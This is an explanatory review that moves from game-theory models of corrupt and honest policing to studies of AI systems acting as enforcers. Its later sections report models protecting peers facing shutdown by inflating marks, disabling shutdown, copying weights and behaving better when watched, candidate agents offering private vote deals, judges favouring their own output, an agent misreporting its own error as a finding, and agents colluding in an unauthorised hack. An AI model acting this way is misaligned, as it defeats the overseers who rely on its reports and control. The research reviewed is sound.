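Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán dropped that restriction in a 2011 model called the corruption game. Its enforcers can cheat, and other enforcers punish them less than they punish ordinary cheats. In the model, such enforcers exploit cooperators but can keep the rest of the population cooperating by making it unprofitable for anyone else to cheat. Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson had already pointed out that a cheat has a motive to punish other cheats, because that leaves more cooperators to exploit.

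Corruption can also overcome second-order free-riding, because a corrupt enforcer's gains from cheating make up for what it loses by punishing. Wasp police that lay eggs themselves may be an example. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán suggested that economic policy could use corruption to benefit a society by always punishing enforcers less than other people.

In *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) reconsidered that conclusion. Corruption seems to harm human societies, and some animals police without it. In *Diacamma* ants, for instance, workers with inactive ovaries attack nestmates whose ovaries have developed. The new model changes the corruption game only by adding a small transfer of payoff from cooperators to any enforcer they meet.

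Individuals meet in pairs and follow one of four strategies. Cooperators cooperate and never punish, and defectors cheat and never punish. Honest enforcers cooperate and punish cheats. Corrupt enforcers cheat and also punish cheats, including each other. The table shows what the individual in each row receives from one meeting:

| | Meets a cooperator | Meets a defector | Meets an honest enforcer | Meets a corrupt enforcer |
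|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | *r* | −*s* | *r* − *e* | −*s* − *e* |
| Defector | *t* | 0 | *t* − *p* | −*p* |
| Honest enforcer | *r* + *e* | −*s* − *c* | *r* | −*s* − *c* |
| Corrupt enforcer | *t* + *e* | −*c* | *t* − *q* | −*q* − *c* |

Here *r* is a payoff and has nothing to do with relatedness. It is what each of two cooperating partners receives. The other symbols are:

- *t*, the payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates
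- *s*, the loss from cooperating with a partner who cheats
- *p*, the loss to a defector when an enforcer punishes it
- *q*, the loss to a corrupt enforcer when another enforcer punishes it
- *c*, the loss to an enforcer each time it punishes
- *e*, the small payment from a cooperator to an enforcer

Strategies that do better than average become commoner. Corruption is stable if

*p* > *q* + *c*.

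A defector that meets a corrupt enforcer loses *p*. A corrupt enforcer that meets another loses *q* from being punished and *c* from punishing in return. If *p* is greater than *q* + *c*, defectors cannot replace the corrupt enforcers.

Honest policing is stable if *p* > *t* − *r* and *q* is greater than roughly *t* − *r*. Among honest enforcers, a defector gets *t* − *p* and a corrupt enforcer gets *t* − *q*, and both payoffs must be less than the *r* an honest enforcer gets. The condition on *q* is approximate because honest enforcers can still persist alongside a few corrupt ones if *q* is just below *t* − *r*.

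Universal defection is stable whatever the penalties. In a population of defectors, another defector gets a payoff of 0 and every other strategy gets a negative payoff, so neither kind of enforcer can spread.

### A worked example

Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin ran simulations with *t* = 4, *r* = 2, *s* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.01. The table shows how the outcome depends on the penalty for corrupt enforcers when the penalty for ordinary defectors, *p*, is 5. The shares and average payoffs follow from the payoffs above.

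| Penalty for corrupt enforcers (*q*) | Is corruption stable? | Cooperators under corruption | Average payoff under corruption | Is honest policing stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (5 > 1.2) | 9% | −0.75 | No (1 < 2) |
| 3 | Yes (5 > 3.2) | 52% | 0.56 | Yes (3 > 2) |
| 5 | No (5 < 5.2) | – | – | Yes (5 > 2) |

Everyone gets 2 under honest policing and 0 under universal defection. At *q* = 3, corrupt police leave the population better off than no police, but much worse off than honest police. At *q* = 1, they are worse than no police, because corruption is so attractive that 91 per cent of the population are corrupt enforcers, who mostly meet and punish one another. Even in the corruption game, then, corrupt police benefit the group only when punishment of the police is fairly severe.

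At *q* = 3 the outcome depends on how the population starts. Simulations that began with nearly everyone cooperating and no designated enforcers always ended in corruption or universal defection. Of those that began with nearly everyone corrupt, up to 80 per cent ended in honest policing when both penalties were harsh and about equal. The rest collapsed into universal defection, so ending the privileges of corrupt police carries a risk.

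Once honest policing was established, it survived in every run as long as both penalties stayed above *t* − *r*, even if corrupt enforcers were again punished more lightly than defectors. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin also found that punishing corrupt enforcers and ordinary cheats equally worked better for reaching honesty than punishing corrupt enforcers much more harshly.

*Hypocrisy and Corruption* (Eldakar, Kammeyer and colleagues, 2018) likewise found that the distribution of power matters. A powerful and selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic when power was very unequal, but the whole group did the punishing when it was more equal.

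### How much depends on the small payment?

Honest policing depends on *e* being positive, however small. If *e* were zero, honest enforcers and cooperators who never punish would do equally well in a population without cheats. Chance could then replace the enforcers with these cooperators, and cheats could return. If *e* is negative, honest policing is never stable.

The reward is too small to offset much punishing. With the values above, an honest enforcer gains 0.01 from each meeting with a cooperator and loses 0.2 each time it punishes a defector, so it does better than a plain cooperator only if fewer than about one in 21 of the individuals it meets are defectors. The reward therefore helps keep enforcers honest mainly where defectors are already rare.

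Cooperators can also stop paying. When everyone else is an honest enforcer, a cooperator that pays nothing does as well as the enforcers, so such cooperators can become more common by chance. In simulations with random fluctuations, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin found that honest policing could disappear this way. The population then behaves as it does in the original corruption game.

For humans, they justify *e* with evidence that people gain status by expressing anger at injustice. Monetary rewards may work differently. In the experiments in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), one player received $20 and could keep it or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take away some of the first player's money. Third players who earned a bonus each time they did this punished 72 per cent of selfish choices, compared with 51 per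 cent for those who were unpaid. But the paid players also punished more of the fair choices, 23 per cent compared with 8 per cent.

Players shared less when they knew the punisher was earning a bonus, and the drop began before the punishers had done anything. In another experiment, a program punished every selfish choice and no fair ones, but people who thought they faced a paid punisher still shared less after eight rounds. The difference disappeared only when the rules prevented punishers from penalising fair choices. Players who stood to receive a share didn't foresee this, and more of them chose a paid punisher than an unpaid one or none, which reduced their own earnings.

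These experiments challenge the model's assumption that enforcers never punish cooperators. If a payment tempts enforcers to punish cooperators, it can undo the cooperation it was supposed to protect. The experiments don't refute the model, though, because their bonus rewarded punishing, while enforcers in the model receive *e* whether or not they punish anyone.

### When cheats bribe the police

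Enforcers can also profit by letting other cheats go. Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2014), in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, modelled bribery in a population of 100. Groups of five players drawn from it meet to fund a common project, to which each player can contribute one unit. The project triples the total and returns it in equal shares, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit and would do better to contribute nothing.

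Peer-punishers contribute to the project and fine free-riders themselves. Pool-punishers contribute and also pay 0.7 to a central authority, which fines everyone who has not paid it, including peer-punishers. Bribers contribute nothing but pay the authority 0.35 to leave them alone. The population can also include plain cooperators, free-riders and loners, who stay out of the project for a small fixed payoff.

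Without bribery, pool-punishers take over, and heavier central fines speed their takeover. Bribery reverses the effect of heavier fines. When bribery is possible and fines are light, peer-punishers make up about 93 per cent of the population in the long run, and 95 per cent of players contribute. When fines are heavy, pool-punishers are the most common type at 35 per cent, followed by loners at 20 per cent and bribers at 19 per cent, and only about half of the players contribute.

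Heavy fines fail because bribers buy protection from them. The fines fall instead on peer-punishers, who have no such protection and are the only players who would have fined the bribers. This result depends on the authority treating unofficial enforcers as offenders. When Abdallah and colleagues added players who both pay the authority and punish cheats themselves, those players made up 96 per cent of the population under heavy fines, and cooperation stayed high.

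*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model where individuals enforce cooperation by punishing or rewarding others. Cooperation was highest when a central institution fined only defectors. Fining enforcers as well reduced the benefit, and fining only enforcers left cooperation no higher than with no institution.

Bribes can also sustain policing. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) models cheats who sometimes offer bribes and police who sometimes accept them. When cheats are common, bribes help police recover what they paid to fund enforcement, so police can spread. Cooperators then replace the police because cooperators avoid that payment, and cheats replace the cooperators. The three types either keep cycling or settle into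 a steady mixture.

The steady mixture is stable only if police gain more from bribes than cheats lose through bribes and fines together. This is an odd assumption, because a bribe that only moves money from cheats to police cannot satisfy it.

### Checking the umpire

Police who take bribes may lose the business of honest people. In *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019) modelled this with two players who meet under an umpire. Each player can give up 0.5 to provide the other with a benefit of 1, and each pays the umpire a fee of 0.2. An honest umpire fines a player 2 units for giving nothing, while a corrupt one takes a bribe of 0.2 instead.

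Two cooperators each end up with 0.3 under an honest umpire. A player who cheats a cooperator ends up with −1.2 under an honest umpire and 0.6 under a corrupt one. Before the game, "prudent" players give up 0.1 to find out which kind of umpire they have, and they withdraw if that kind does not suit them. "Optimistic" players keep the 0.1 and risk playing without knowing.

If all umpires are corrupt, the player population settles at three quarters prudent cooperators, who refuse to play, and one quarter optimistic defectors. A corrupt umpire then earns only when two defectors meet, which happens in one pairing out of 16, so it averages 0.05 per pairing. An honest umpire would collect both players' fees every time, or 0.4 per pairing. Because umpires copy others that earn more, honesty spreads.

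But once most umpires are honest, checking them wastes 0.1 units of payoff, so optimistic cooperators replace prudent ones. Corrupt umpires then lose hardly any customers and earn a little extra from the occasional cheat. Corruption returns, cooperation collapses, and checking becomes worthwhile again.

In small populations where players and umpires rarely try new strategies, this cycle repeats indefinitely. With ten umpires, honest ones outnumber corrupt ones by about 2.5 to 1 over the long run, and in this version of the model the ratio does not depend on the size of the fine, the fee or the bribe. In larger populations with more experimentation, corruption can settle at a steady level. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that regular cycles are hard to find in historical records.

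In this model, honest umpires can return only if checking an umpire is cheap. With the fee and bribe above, a check can cost at most about 0.28. The umpires must also depend on fees from customers who can leave. A police force with a guaranteed income would lose no income when honest people stopped trusting it.

### Do heavier penalties reduce crime?

Police may also neglect their work without taking bribes, because inspecting people takes effort. In the standard inspection game, citizens choose whether to commit a crime and inspectors choose whether to check them. Suppose a crime gains the citizen 4, checking lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and catching a criminal raises it by 4. Checking then breaks even when one citizen in four is a criminal. When crime is rarer than that, inspectors stop checking, and crime rises past that level until more checking brings it down again.

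The equilibrium crime rate is therefore 25 per cent whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty from 10 to 40 only reduces how often inspectors need to check, from 40 per cent of the time to 10 per cent. Raising the inspectors' reward from 4 to 10 would cut crime to 10 per cent.

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) argued that penalties matter after all in populations of limited size. They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful peers. The crime rate in such a population swings up and down until chance eliminates either crime or obedience to the law. Crime usually died out when the penalty was very large or only slightly greater than the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

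When inspectors were extremely scarce, the penalty again made no difference. If crime began below the rate at which checking breaks even, inspectors stopped checking and crime took over. A population that started more law-abiding could therefore end up with more crime.

These results depend on nobody reinventing a crime that has died out. In Lee and colleagues' model, lost strategies can reappear, and corruption always comes back. The benefit of very large penalties also depends on a technical assumption that inspectors change their behaviour more slowly when the penalty is large. The standard result looks more reliable as a guide to what motivates police, although it implies that inspectors who check only for the reward need some crime to continue.

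### Do corrupt police help human groups?

The original corruption game predicted that corruption would be universal among human enforcers and would go with more cooperation and greater wellbeing. Studies cited by Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin found instead that corruption varies widely between societies, and that more corrupt societies tend to have more crime, less trust and less investment. The Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa, cooperate on a large scale by punishing free-riders collectively, without large differences in power.

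Comparisons between countries cannot show what causes what, since poverty or distrust could also encourage corruption. Experiments avoid that problem. In *Corrupt third parties undermine trust and prosocial behaviour between people*, Spadaro, Molho and colleagues (2022) had participants watch someone behave dishonestly in a dice game, then play a trust game in which that person was the punisher. Corrupt punishers reduced participants' trust in each other as well as in the punisher.

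Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* describes an experiment in which leaders could punish people who failed to contribute to a common fund. Allowing bribes reduced contributions by 25 per cent. Leaders with more power to punish were about twice as likely to accept bribes, which is broadly in line with Abdallah and colleagues' model.

The bribery experiment compares corruptible leaders with leaders who could not take bribes. It is good evidence against tolerating corruption where honest enforcement is possible, but it does not test whether corrupt police are better than none, which is the stronger part of the corruption game's case. Muthukrishna (2017), in *Corruption, cooperation, and the evolution of prosocial institutions*, offers a reason to expect corruption even among cooperative people. He treats corruption as a conflict between scales of cooperation, in which a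 briber and an official cooperate with each other at the expense of the larger group.

In all these models, the definition of cheating is fixed before policing starts, but human enforcers often write the rules too. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, argue that rules tend to favour whoever is best able to enforce them. Such rules can still help everyone when interests overlap. For example, after a dispute over a borrowed horse, Cheyenne chiefs banned borrowing horses without permission.

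Where interests diverge, the powerful can make it an offence to withhold what they want. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, some networks of villages treated all lineages as equals, and villagers there owed their headmen no tribute. In networks under a single chief, villagers unrelated to him had to give him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed. A chief who collects this tribute and punishes those who withhold it breaks no rule, and he would not be corrupt under any of the models above. Singh and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate their argument, so they are not evidence of how common the pattern is.

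## What happens when AI systems judge or sanction other AI systems?

In the theoretical models of corruption, enforcers copy whichever strategy earns the most. A language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, brings habits from that training into any game it plays, and researchers can't work out those habits from the payoffs alone. They therefore describe a game to several copies of a language model, each acting as a separate "agent", and record what the agents choose.

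### Which models punish?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues ran on people in 2006. Seven AI agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If all seven were in one group, a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token, so free-riders earned the most. Each agent also chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could spend up to 20 extra tokens on rewarding or fining each other. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took away three.

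| Agents | Average contribution | Rounds in the group with sanctions | Fines per reward | Average payoff | Payoff if nobody had fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% (late rounds) | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 43.2 |
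| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 47.5 |

People fined more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They cooperated less reliably than the others, and o1-mini agents gave five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time.

The last column follows from the rules of the game. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total, each token spent on a fine reduces it by four, and rewards only move tokens between agents. A fine therefore helps the group only if it raises contributions by at least 6.7 tokens for each token the punisher spends. GPT-4o agents never fined anyone and earned the most, although Llama agents contributed far more. The averages don't show whether Llama's contributions would have fallen without the fines, since agents that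 contribute because of a threat look the same as agents that would have contributed anyway, as in a quiet insect colony.

The prompt gave the agents no goal, so o1-mini may have treated the game as a textbook exercise whose standard answer is to contribute nothing. In its written reasoning, o1-mini refers to maximising its own payoff when nothing enforces cooperation, which fits this explanation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold the game as a story and varied its numbers for Llama and o1-mini, and the difference between the two models mostly persisted. This makes a quirk of wording a less likely explanation, but o1-mini could still be imitating economics textbooks. The evidence for some models is also thin, with o3-mini at high effort playing only one game.

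A threat can work only on agents that respond to it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family in a similar game with four players and ten rounds. Adding the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Teo attributes this to the models picking a level of cooperation that suits the type of game and then barely revising it. They kept contributing even in the last round, when nobody could punish them later. These are fairly small models, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the result may not apply to stronger ones.

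### Putting one agent in charge

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a single manager the power to punish. Groups of five agents played 20 rounds of a public goods game, and the manager could see each agent's contribution and hand out fines and rewards. The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. An agent counted as cooperating in any round where it contributed anything.

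Without a manager, Grok agents cooperated in 16 per cent of rounds and Qwen agents never did. With a manager, cooperation rose to 100 per cent for Grok and to between 56 and 76 per cent for Qwen. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager, but only agents in the groups with managers could talk to each other. In another of their experiments, talking alone raised cooperation from 4.5 to 95 per cent for Grok and to 62 per cent for Qwen. Conversation could therefore explain most of the apparent effect of enforcement.

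Their mixed groups give a fairer comparison, because all of them could talk. Each contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, every mix reached at least 99 per cent cooperation. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the mixes that included Qwen and by half a point in the mix that did not. When Qwen and Grok were in the same group, their contributions drifted towards zero by the last round. But four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. Enforcement seems to matter most when a group has more than one persistent free-rider.

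Even with a manager, Qwen agents still broke between 13 and 33 per cent of their promises about what they would contribute. Most models broke more promises when managers punished anonymously than when they punished openly.

The managers' own conduct is more relevant to whom police serve. Agents voted on the manager every five rounds and could send private messages before each vote. When the job paid nothing, only Claude and Qwen agents offered private deals. When it paid five tokens a round, every model except GPT-4o did so, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 deals per 100 agent-rounds. Agents who wanted the job offered these deals to voters, unlike in the bribery models, where cheats pay the police to leave them alone.

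The game partly encouraged this, since it asked candidates for campaign speeches and gave them a private channel for deals. Politicians in human writing often trade favours for votes, and a model that imitates that writing would do the same. Both versions of the game had the private channel, so imitation does not explain away the effect of the salary. But it could be how the salary has its effect, by making a model more likely to act out the story of a scheming candidate.

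Groups rarely voted out their managers. Groups made up of one model never did so in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 8.3 per cent of theirs. This need not be a failure, since a group that already cooperates has little reason to change its manager. But copies of one model tend to reason alike, so if one misses a manager's abuses, the others probably will too.

### Do AI judges favour their own work?

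Honeybees that police their nestmates must be able to tell a worker's egg from the queen's. An AI enforcer would similarly have to assess what another system has done, and developers already use models to grade other models' answers. Many of these judges give their own answers high marks. A good model's answers may really be better, so high marks alone aren't evidence of bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's marks for its own answers with reference marks that stand in for the answers' true quality.

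*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a similar check to medical answers, comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to something in the text. Removing the written marking criteria did not weaken the bias.

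The size and direction of the bias vary between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025), which controls for the quality of the answers, found self-preference in GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias was about 0.02, roughly the difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it mattered mainly when scores were close. In *UDA* (2025), judges' bias on one set of questions ranged from 38 per cent against their own answers to 90 per cent in favour of them. Greater capability doesn't seem to remove the bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more advanced models were no less biased and sometimes more so.

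Raw score gaps can exaggerate how much an AI judge favours its own replies. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three models rate the psychological safety of chatbots' replies. The Gemini judge gave Gemini's own replies an average of 4.14, while the GPT-5 and Claude judges gave the same replies 3.16. Most of this one-point gap reflects Gemini's general leniency, since its average across all the replies was 4.56, about 0.7 above the average of the other two judges. Gemini also rated its own replies below its overall average.

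An AI judge may simply prefer text that it finds predictable, and its own text is the most predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) was designed to test this for families of models by recording how likely each answer was according to each judge. An earlier study by Walter Laurito and colleagues reported that language models favour text written by language models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed that study's data and detected no extra preference for a judge's own model. If that is right, a panel of judges from several companies could cancel out each judge's preference for its own text but not a preference that they all share.

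Such a preference would matter most when the alternative is human work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet models preferred their own output to better human work.

This could be loyalty to their own style or poor judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length in one experiment that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A model that cannot spot such a mistake while working is unlikely to spot it while grading. Both explanations lead to the same mistake for people relying on an enforcer, but only poor judgement should fade as models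 improve.

Researchers who study AI misconduct face the same difficulty. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams, some with a cheating teammate. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 to judge whether each agent had reported the cheating, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the seven models under study. The experimenters hid the models' names from the judges, a precaution that achieved little in the medical study. Using a second judge from another company is a better check.

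### Grading a colleague that may be shut down

A low score matters more if it leads to the other system's removal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by Yujin Potter and colleagues, asked models to assess or manage another AI agent when following instructions would lead to that agent's shutdown. In one scenario, the model scored 20 of the agent's answers, which the experimenters had designed to fail. In another, a server was about to close, and the model had to move recent files off it but leave older ones, including the other agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

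All eight models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its marks, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied its weights elsewhere or behaved differently when they thought nobody was watching. They protected even agents with a record of being uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more, at rates of up to 99 per cent. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting a peer (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

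A second article in Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' possible explanations. The models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity".

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, tested the last idea by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. In the four models tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. The models' reports described the employee as a person in nearly every case, so they had evidently detected the change. The results can therefore be explained without solidarity among AI systems. Leniency towards everyone is still a serious fault in an enforcer, and both studies found that models were more lenient towards a peer with whom they had a good working relationship. AI enforcers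 that work for long periods beside the systems they monitor could become more lenient towards them.

The replication covered five models with 50 trials per condition and found the same pattern in most scenarios, but not always the same rates. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their original code, possibly because Google had altered the model. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more and made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less. In the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less often, though not at every step up in size.

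Role-play could plausibly explain some of this behaviour. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, notes that the instructions came from a fictional company called OpenBrain. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems turn against people, uses the same name for its leading AI company, so a model could have recognised the kind of story it was in.

A model can also behave better when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one sentence saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Laboratory results may therefore predict behaviour elsewhere less well for the newest models than they did for older ones.

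The replication also describes one incident from outside such experiments, in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. No agent in that account was policing another, but their cooperation did not depend on a scenario invented by an experimenter.

### Does restraint survive selection?

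Policing in the insects and genes of earlier sections evolved over many generations, whereas these experiments mostly test a finished model for a few rounds. A few studies add selection. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which each could give up resources to benefit another. After each generation the higher-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises the results after ten generations: cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents and did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents. When Vallinder and Hughes also let agents give up resources to punish others, the Claude agents earned more than they had without punishment, but the other two models did not benefit.

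Selection may not have caused these changes. Each new agent rewrites the strategy it receives, and if a model tends to make strategies more generous when rewriting them, cooperation will rise regardless of which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this problem. The market study adds a neutral condition without selection to address it, and also hides the market's rules from the agents so that they cannot plan around them.

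*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) includes punishers in an experiment where eight agents followed assigned strategies and could switch to others. Increasing the payoff that agents lost by punishing changed which strategy took over. When two strategies earned the same payoff, the agents switched between them at random, much as honest enforcers and cooperators who never punish can replace each other by chance in Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin's model. The results are preliminary, and they test the theory behind the strategies more than the models' own tendencies, because the agents acted as their assigned strategies prescribed.

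Much longer simulations exist, but they don't include policing. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 2,000 generations of users who copied the choice of model and the general instructions of more successful users. Populations risked settling on outcomes that were poor for everyone, especially in large groups. In *CoopEval* (2026), a mixed population shifted towards whichever models scored best. GPT-4o, Qwen-30B and one version of Gemini disappeared. Qwen-30B did worse as its competitors changed, so a model's success depended on which other models were present.

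No experiment has followed a population of AI enforcers evolving over many generations. The closest is Vallinder and Hughes's version with punishment, which ran for ten generations. In all these studies, selection changes the written strategies or which finished models are used, but not the models' weights. Developers also retrain the weights, which could change an enforcer more deeply.

The replication of the peer-preservation study tested published copies of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of its training. The rates of four kinds of peer protection added up to 16.3 per cent after the first stage tested, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 in the finished model. Copying the peer's weights to safety fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who checked only for copied weights would therefore have seen a drop of more than two thirds,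 although the total barely changed. This is limited evidence about the effects of training, since it comes from one small model whose training was not aimed at peer protection.

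## Do the biological conditions carry over to AI enforcers?

We can still only theorize about how AI enforcers would change if people copied, adjusted and replaced them for years. Most of the theoretical debate has been about whether AI systems in general will evolve to be selfish.

### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will favour AI systems that are willing to deceive people or break rules, because companies and armies will adopt whichever systems achieve the most, and such systems have more options. One defence he proposed is an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems with different goals, helped by people, would band together to stop any one of them from seizing control. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective that holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

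The idea comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. In many social animals the strongest male dominates the group, but Boehm argued that humans resist domination because weaker individuals combine against the strong, and because weapons make strength matter less. Hendrycks points out that such a coalition works only while no member is stronger than the rest combined. In practice the limit is lower, because everyone is unlikely to join. If a quarter of the remaining power stays neutral, a member with 43 per cent of the total can match the coalition. Hendrycks also notes that power is often heavily concentrated at the top, and that a weak AI system may have no equivalent of the pistol, which lets a weak person defeat a strong one.

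The main danger is collusion. AI systems that can cooperate against one of their own can also cooperate against people. Hendrycks says this would be catastrophic, although he thinks a group of systems with differing goals is plausibly less risky than a single powerful one. He therefore wants the Leviathan to depend on people, but he doubts that the dependence would last, because people have little to offer advanced AI systems. Developers could build systems that need human wellbeing to work properly, but he expects that systems would eventually evolve ways around that need.

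Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it disregards people, even if it is generous to other AI systems. A Leviathan whose members never cheated one another could therefore succeed completely at policing and still be selfish in his sense.

### Does selection by people make AI systems selfish?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks confuses blind selection, which favors whatever survives and multiplies, with breeding, in which people select for the traits they want. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, current AI systems are domesticated, since developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw.

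They acknowledge that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, because an army could breed them to be lethal. They also agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral" by copying themselves and competing without human supervision. But they reject the inference that competition in a market makes the products selfish.

Hendrycks had already answered part of this in an appendix. He argued that people mostly select for what keeps them competitive, so a developer that breeds restraint into its systems may lose to one that does not. He also argued that people may be unable to withdraw a system once they depend on it, and that a breeder has nothing to select against if a system behaves well whenever it might be caught. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would only hide selfish aims if it already had them, so deception can't explain how selfishness began. That seems right about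 origins, but anyone choosing an enforcer would still face a risk, because training could produce a bad habit by accident, and the habit would persist unless selection removed it.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took up the argument in 2026. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from the open environment. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thought they had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions.

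AI enforcers would start in a breeder scenario, because somebody has to appoint them. How they evolve after that depends on what their breeders can observe and are willing to reward.

### Are people part of the collective?

The comparison with biology applies only if AI enforcers differ from one another, new ones are copied or adapted from old ones, and results determine which ones stay in use. These are roughly the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and they can hold even if people do all the choosing. Enforcers may vary in their model weights, their written instructions or the company that makes them. An enforcer "gains" in this sense when its design becomes more common, regardless of any goals the system may have. If a developer built one enforcer and never changed or replaced it, these conditions would not hold, and only the enforcer's training would matter.

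Where the premise holds, biology gives reason both to expect good policing and to worry about whom it would serve. As Frank concludes, policing spreads only when the benefits of a more successful group flow back to the police and their kin. The group here is the one the police belong to. If AI enforcers belong to a collective of AI systems, selection could make them very good at protecting that collective, which would not automatically include people.

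Biology offers three positions that people might occupy instead:

| Position | What protects it | How far people share that protection | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen bee | Workers pass on their genes through her offspring | AI designs spread through people's decisions, but people carry no part of a design | AI systems that can produce their own successors |
| A host, such as a pea plant | It feeds useful partners and starves the others | People control computing power and can withdraw it | Undetected misconduct, or partners that can go elsewhere |
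| A gene on another chromosome | It leaves the body in the same offspring as the police do | People and AI systems have no joint offspring | – |

For now, people have some of a queen's advantages. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will at first decide which AI systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. Under that assumption, an enforcer that lost people's approval could not pass on its design. But some wasp workers kill their queen once she has little left to produce for them, and people could similarly stop being useful to AI designs.

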